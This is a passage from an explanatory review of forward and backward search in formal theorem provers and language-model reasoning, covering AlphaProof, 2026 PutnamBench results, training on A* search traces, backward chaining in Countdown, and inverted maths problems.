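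AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at that competition, taking two to three days for each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and the two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Hubert and colleagues used a separate system for geometry because Lean's library lacked the necessary material, so their choice isn't evidence that geometry requires forward search.

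The paper, published in November 2025, reports that AlphaProof solved 96.3% of the miniF2F test problems with two minutes of computing per problem on a single specialised chip. On PutnamBench problems that the researchers had kept out of training, it solved 27.9% with the same amount of computing and 39.4% with 12 hours. For the hardest problems, the system could also generate many variants, such as simpler versions and possible lemmas, and train on those before trying again. This raised the PutnamBench result to 56.1%, using 500 chip-days per problem.

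HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof both search backward through tactics, but HyperTree Proof Search solved 41.0% of the miniF2F test problems and AlphaProof solved 96.3%. The direction of search can hardly account for such a large gap, and neither can the researchers' use of different versions of the benchmark. AlphaProof's model was five times as large, and it trained on about 80 million formal problems that another model had translated from ordinary language. The published ablations cover computing time and the training variants, but not the direction of search.

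### Provers in 2026

Formal provers improved rapidly in 2026. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists results as of January on PutnamBench, which had grown to 672 problems. Aleph Prover had solved 668, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 581, and Hilbert had solved 462. By September, Aleph Prover, Midas Prover and three others had each solved all 672, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). On the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

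These figures record success and, in some cases, cost, but not the direction in which the provers searched. They show that the same prover can solve more problems with a larger budget. Aleph Prover solved 500 PutnamBench problems with a spending limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400, and 668 with $1,400.

Some of the largest projects also start from a proof that people have already found. Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It worked from a human-written plan for the formal proof in 8 dimensions and from the original paper in 24. In both cases, mathematicians had already found the main intermediate claims, so the result is little evidence of how a prover would find them by itself.

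Several provers now solve every problem in PutnamBench, so researchers can't tell from its success rates whether forward or backward steps work better. They could test this directly by giving one model the same theorems and budget in two conditions, allowing only backward tactics in one and only `have` steps from known facts in the other, and counting how many steps it tries before it finds a proof.

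## Training models to search toward the goal

AlphaGeometry's training proofs contained only the steps each theorem needed. A model can also train on records of the search itself, including some of its unnecessary steps. Opedal and colleagues trained small language models this way in their work on A* to test whether the models could learn a forward search guided by the goal.

### Turning a search into sentences

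The researchers wrote a short block of text for every conclusion that A* added to its queue, naming the premises and the rule behind it. In one of their ProofWriter examples, the facts are that Bob is cold, Erin is nice, Gary is nice and Harry is blue, and the goal is "Gary is quiet". The text has four blocks:

| Step | Premises | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gary is nice | Anyone nice is furry | Gary is furry |
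| 2 | Gary is nice | If Gary is nice, he is smart | Gary is smart |
| 3 | Gary is nice and furry | Anyone nice and furry is cold | Gary is cold |
| 4 | Gary is cold | Anyone cold is quiet | Gary is quiet |

The proof doesn't need step 2, which the search added when it processed "Gary is nice". But the search includes no steps about Bob, Erin or Harry, although the rules apply to them too. A search that ignored the goal would write ten blocks for this problem, six of them about those three.

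An earlier format, used by Lucas Lehnert and colleagues, recorded the queue operations and their cost values but not the premises behind each conclusion, so a reader couldn't reconstruct the proof. Opedal and colleagues include the premises but omit the cost values, so their models have to follow A*'s order without writing down the estimates that determine it.

The researchers measured efficiency in two ways, both relative to the shortest proof. The first counts the written steps. Gary's proof needs three and the text has four, so its efficiency is 75%. The second counts the different statements used as premises, which is closer to what A* minimises. The text uses only the three that the proof needs, so it scores 100%. The ten-block version would score 30% on the first measure and 38% on the second. Both measures cover only valid proofs, so a model that solves a few problems without detours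 can score higher than one that solves many with some detours.

### Imitating A*

The researchers trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 9,207 ProofWriter problems whose shortest proofs had a depth of at least 3. They compared three search orders. One used no estimate of the distance to the goal, and another used the exact distance. The third used a rough estimate that treats each premise of a rule as if it were enough by itself, so "Charlie is big" would count as one step from "Charlie is quiet".

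Before training, both models produced almost no valid proofs, even with worked examples in the prompt, and often made up rules. After training on A* records, the larger of the two was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model given ten examples in its prompt. Training on A* also led to more accurate and efficient proofs than training on the search without an estimate. The rough and exact estimates gave similar accuracy, but the exact one gave better efficiency.

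The results were different on DeepRD, a generator of logic problems with a much larger search space. These problems start from a single fact with 4 to 8 branches, and the goal is 5 to 10 steps away. Models trained on records of searches guided by the exact distance to the goal solved relatively few problems, though they did so efficiently. Training on records of searches that used no distance estimate gave the highest accuracy but inefficient proofs.

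A likely reason is that the records of the exact search leave out the hardest part, which is working out which branch is right. The program computes all the distances beforehand, so the search picks the right branch immediately. A model that imitates it has to identify this branch without writing any exploration, much like the first step in Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs. A search without an estimate extends all the branches level by level, so each step requires only the next applicable rule. Opedal and colleagues also conclude that the exact distance is hard to learn in a large search space. They expect more data to help, since they had only 2,000 DeepRD training problems.

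### Rewarding efficient proofs

After this imitation stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several proofs of each problem and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They compared four rewards. One gave 1 point to any valid proof, and another gave less to valid proofs with more steps. The other two used A*'s priority values, with either the rough or the exact estimate. For a valid proof, the A* reward simplifies to

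reward = 2^(1 − *x*/*x*\*)

where *x* is the sum of the priority values of all the statements that the model used as premises, and *x*\* is the same sum for A*'s own run. Matching A* earns 1, and doubling its sum earns 0.5. An invalid proof earns 0. The values come from individual steps, but the formula combines them into one score for the whole proof.

On ProofWriter, all four rewards made the models more accurate than imitation alone. The 3-billion-parameter model's best scores were 93.5% accuracy and 97.5% efficiency, compared with 79.6% and 94.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The plain correctness reward gave the highest accuracy. The A* rewards gave the highest efficiency when measured by premises used, and the step-count reward gave the highest when measured by steps written.

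This trade-off makes sense for a forward search, because a detour can't invalidate the proof and may be useful. A reward for efficiency discourages detours even when the model can't yet predict which branch leads to the goal. On DeepRD, the step-count reward produced efficient proofs but mostly lower accuracy than the A* rewards. The A* rewards fell between the step-count and correctness rewards. For the larger model, no reward improved accuracy over imitation alone.

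Reinforcement learning also needs a reasonable starting point. It failed to improve the smaller model on DeepRD after that model had learned to imitate the exact search, probably because the model produced too few valid proofs to reinforce.

All the searches in this study run forward, so it tests the effect of using the goal to guide the search, but not the effect of search direction. A model that writes steps in A*'s order also may not be running A* internally. *ChainSearch* (2026), which trained a model on records of a modified A* search for number puzzles, explicitly does not assume that its model does.

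### Backward chaining in a number game

Those puzzles come from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. A forward solver might try 30 − 25 and then look for ways to combine the result with 3 and 4. A backward solver could notice that 32 is 8 × 4 and look for a way to make 8 from the other three numbers.

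In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used this game to study why reinforcement learning improves some models more than others. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B solved similarly few puzzles at first, but after the same training Qwen solved about 60% and Llama about 30%. The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' text: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and backward chaining. They gave GPT-4o-mini examples of each behaviour and asked it to count how often each one appeared in a response. A phrase such as "we need a number divisible by" would suggest backward chaining.

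The categories overlap, since working back from 32 to 8 also sets a subgoal. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a similar classifier but gives each step only one label. It counts a step as backward chaining if the model uses the goal to infer a condition that a quantity must satisfy, but as forward reasoning if the model just rewrites an expression.

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama. To test whether this mattered, Gandhi and colleagues first primed the models by fine-tuning them on 1,000 solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen behaviours. After reinforcement learning, the primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well if they displayed the behaviours. Priming with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%, so longer responses alone didn't explain the improvement.

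It is less clear how much backward chaining contributes. In models primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and checking more common but backward chaining and subgoal setting rarer. Backward chaining persisted when the priming solutions combined it only with backtracking. But every priming set that contained any of these behaviours included backtracking, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of backward chaining.

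A model may still be working backward even if the count declines. Later in its training, Qwen stopped writing explicit checks such as "which is too high" and tried solutions until one worked. A model could likewise stop writing "we need 8" and still choose numbers that make 8.

The researchers also trained Llama on mathematical web documents that contained the four behaviours, rewritten as questions with reasoning and answers. Llama then matched Qwen after reinforcement learning, while documents with few of these behaviours helped little. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on Countdown examples, but again the result doesn't separate the effect of backward chaining from that of the other three behaviours. *SkillFactory*, an ICLR 2026 paper, teaches skills such as checking and backtracking before reinforcement learning by rearranging a model's own responses, so it doesn't need a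 stronger model to supply examples.

Backward chaining is also only weakly associated with correct answers. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared 28 elements of reasoning in correct and incorrect responses by people and models. Forward chaining was among the elements that most clearly distinguished correct responses in both groups, while backward chaining differed only slightly. This correlation doesn't show that forward chaining caused the better answers.

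### Working backward and inverting the problem

In Countdown, backward chaining means starting from the target. In research on maths word problems, "backward reasoning" often means solving an *inverted problem*, which gives the original problem's answer and leaves out one of its conditions.

Suppose Emma has 2 apples and Jack has 3 more than Emma. The original question is how many they have together. The inverted problem gives the total, 7, and Emma's 2 apples, and asks how many more Jack has than Emma. Either problem can be solved in either direction:

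| Direction | Original problem | Inverted problem |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Jack has 2 + 3 = 5. Together they have 2 + 5 = 7. | Jack has 7 − 2 = 5. He has 5 − 2 = 3 more. |
| Backward | The total requires Jack's number, which is 2 + 3 = 5. The total is 7. | The difference requires Jack's number, which is 7 − 2 = 5. The difference is 3. |

Inverting the problem changes the facts and the goal. Working backward changes where the search starts.

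In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) inverted math problems by replacing one number in each question with a blank and supplying the answer. On GSM8K, GPT-4 solved 92.8% of the original problems but only 38.6% of the inverted ones. This gap doesn't show that GPT-4 was bad at backward search. One remedy was to make the problem look more like an ordinary one, by writing *x* for the blank, stating the answer as a fact and asking for *x*. This raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on the inverted problems from 10.8% to 36.1%.

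Inverted problems can also help check an answer. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) gives the example of finding the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. An OpenAI model favoured 23, but the correct answer is 21. The method hides the 69, gives the model each candidate in turn and has it calculate the sum. For 21, the sum is 21 + 23 + 25 = 69, which matches the original problem. The paper calls this backward reasoning, but the model can calculate the sum by working forward.

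### Training on inverted problems

*MetaMath* (2023) added inverted questions to a model's training data. *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea beyond mathematics with a method called RevThink. For each training question, a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a solution, an inverted question and a solution to the inverted question. A smaller model then learned to produce all three. When tested, the smaller model received only the original question and answered it by reasoning forward.

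Models trained with RevThink scored an average of 13.5 percentage points higher than the untrained models across eight datasets and two small models, and 6.8 points higher than models trained on the forward solutions alone. But training on several forward solutions per question was nearly as good for mathematics. With Mistral-7B, RevThink's lead over that method was 0.5 points on MATH and 1.8 on GSM8K, compared with 21.3 on questions about dates. The study therefore shows that inverted problems can be useful training data, but it does not train or measure a search that starts from the goal.

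### A model that labels its reasoning as backward

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, a paper from September 2026, combined inverted problems with instructions to work backward. They first had DeepSeek-R1 turn each maths problem into three new ones:

- a *condition-swap* problem, which exchanges known and unknown quantities
- a *reverse-intermediate* problem, which gives an intermediate result and asks for the conditions behind it
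- an *error-diagnosis* problem, which asks for the mistake in a faulty solution.

Only the condition-swap problems are fully inverted. The reverse-intermediate problems start from an intermediate result instead of the final answer, and error diagnosis is a different task. The researchers then told DeepSeek-R1 to solve the new problems by starting from the final target and tracing the conditions that target depends on, and to put this reasoning inside a tag that marked it as backward.

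They fine-tuned four models on a mixture of these solutions and ordinary forward ones, starting with easier problems, and then applied reinforcement learning. A separate classifier judged whether each problem suited forward or backward reasoning, and the model received a reward for starting its response with the right tag. The reward also depended on correctness and length. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scored 0.92 on this part of the reward, and one of 12,000 scored 0.38.

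The 14-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3-14B, used backward reasoning on 12% of GSM8K problems, 30% of MATH-500 problems and 22% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It did so on 79% of a set of 300 problems of the three new types.

These figures show that the model learned to distinguish the kinds of problem that the researchers associated with backward reasoning. They are weaker evidence that it searched backward, because the reward checked the tag and that some reasoning was present, but not that the reasoning worked back from the goal. A model could open with the backward tag and then solve an inverted problem forward.

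The 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 86.0% after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 87.9%. The full training therefore improved accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, while making responses 31% shorter. Shorter correct answers received a higher reward, which could explain much of the shortening. Training with the same reward but no backward solutions would show how much backward reasoning contributed.

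The researchers also identified 171 problems in the standard test sets that they considered easier to solve backward. The average accuracy on these problems across the three test sets rose from 80.7% to 85.1%. The percentages imply sets of 79, 80 and 12 problems, so the trained model solved only five more of the 171 than the original. One additional AIME problem accounts for well over half of the increase in the average.

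A cleaner test would change the order of the reasoning on the same problem. *Anchors Enhance Controllability and Reasoning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes such training data, with instructions for rewriting GSM8K and MATH solutions to state the goal and the quantities it requires before any calculation, while keeping the same final answer. Because the solutions are rewritten after the answer has been found, they show only reasoning written in backward order, not a backward search.

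### Proposing the last step first

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reason from Future*, prompted models to work backward on the original problem, without any training. The model proposes the last step that would reach the goal, and the state or quantities needed before that step become the new target. The model then takes one forward step toward this target and repeats the process until its forward steps reach the current target.

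In one of their examples, Jon completes a triathlon by swimming for 40 minutes, cycling for 80 and running for 50. James swims 10% faster, takes 5 minutes longer on the bike and loses to Jon by 10 minutes. The task is to find how long James runs. The model first lists the quantities it needs, which are James's total, swimming and cycling times. His total is 170 + 10 = 180 minutes, so he runs for 180 − 36 − 85 = 59 minutes. With ordinary chain of thought, the model subtracted the 10 minutes instead of adding them and got 39. It had still chosen the right quantities, so the mistake was in a single step rather than in the search.

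The method's effect on search is easier to see in the Game of 24, which is like Countdown with a fixed target. Given the numbers 1, 2, 12 and 12, a model that has proposed 12 + 12 as the last step is less likely to waste a step on 2 + 12. The proposal is a guess, since many other operations also give 24. If it fails, the program returns to an earlier state and prompts the model to avoid that attempt.

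On 100 of these puzzles, Llama 3 8B solved 89% and visited 9.9 states on average. With Cumulative Reasoning, a method that builds intermediate results going forward, it solved 19% and visited 89.8 states. GPT-4 was almost equally accurate with both methods (95% and 94%), so the backward proposals helped the weaker model much more.

Xu and colleagues then added a redundant 1 to each puzzle. This gives the solver more combinations to try, but a solvable puzzle stays solvable because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 76% with Cumulative Reasoning and 89% with backward proposals. Llama 3 8B still solved 85% with the proposals, but visited nearly three times as many states as before.

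On GSM8K, the method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 75.6% with ordinary chain of thought to 83.8%. But when the model had to write the whole backward chain before taking any forward steps, accuracy fell to 69.8%. The researchers suggest that long backward chains go wrong because the model gets no new information from forward steps while writing them. Kazemi and colleagues also found that models wrote worse proofs when they had to write the entire chain backward in one pass. Alternating between the two directions avoids this problem, because the model can use each forward result to work out which quantities it still needs.
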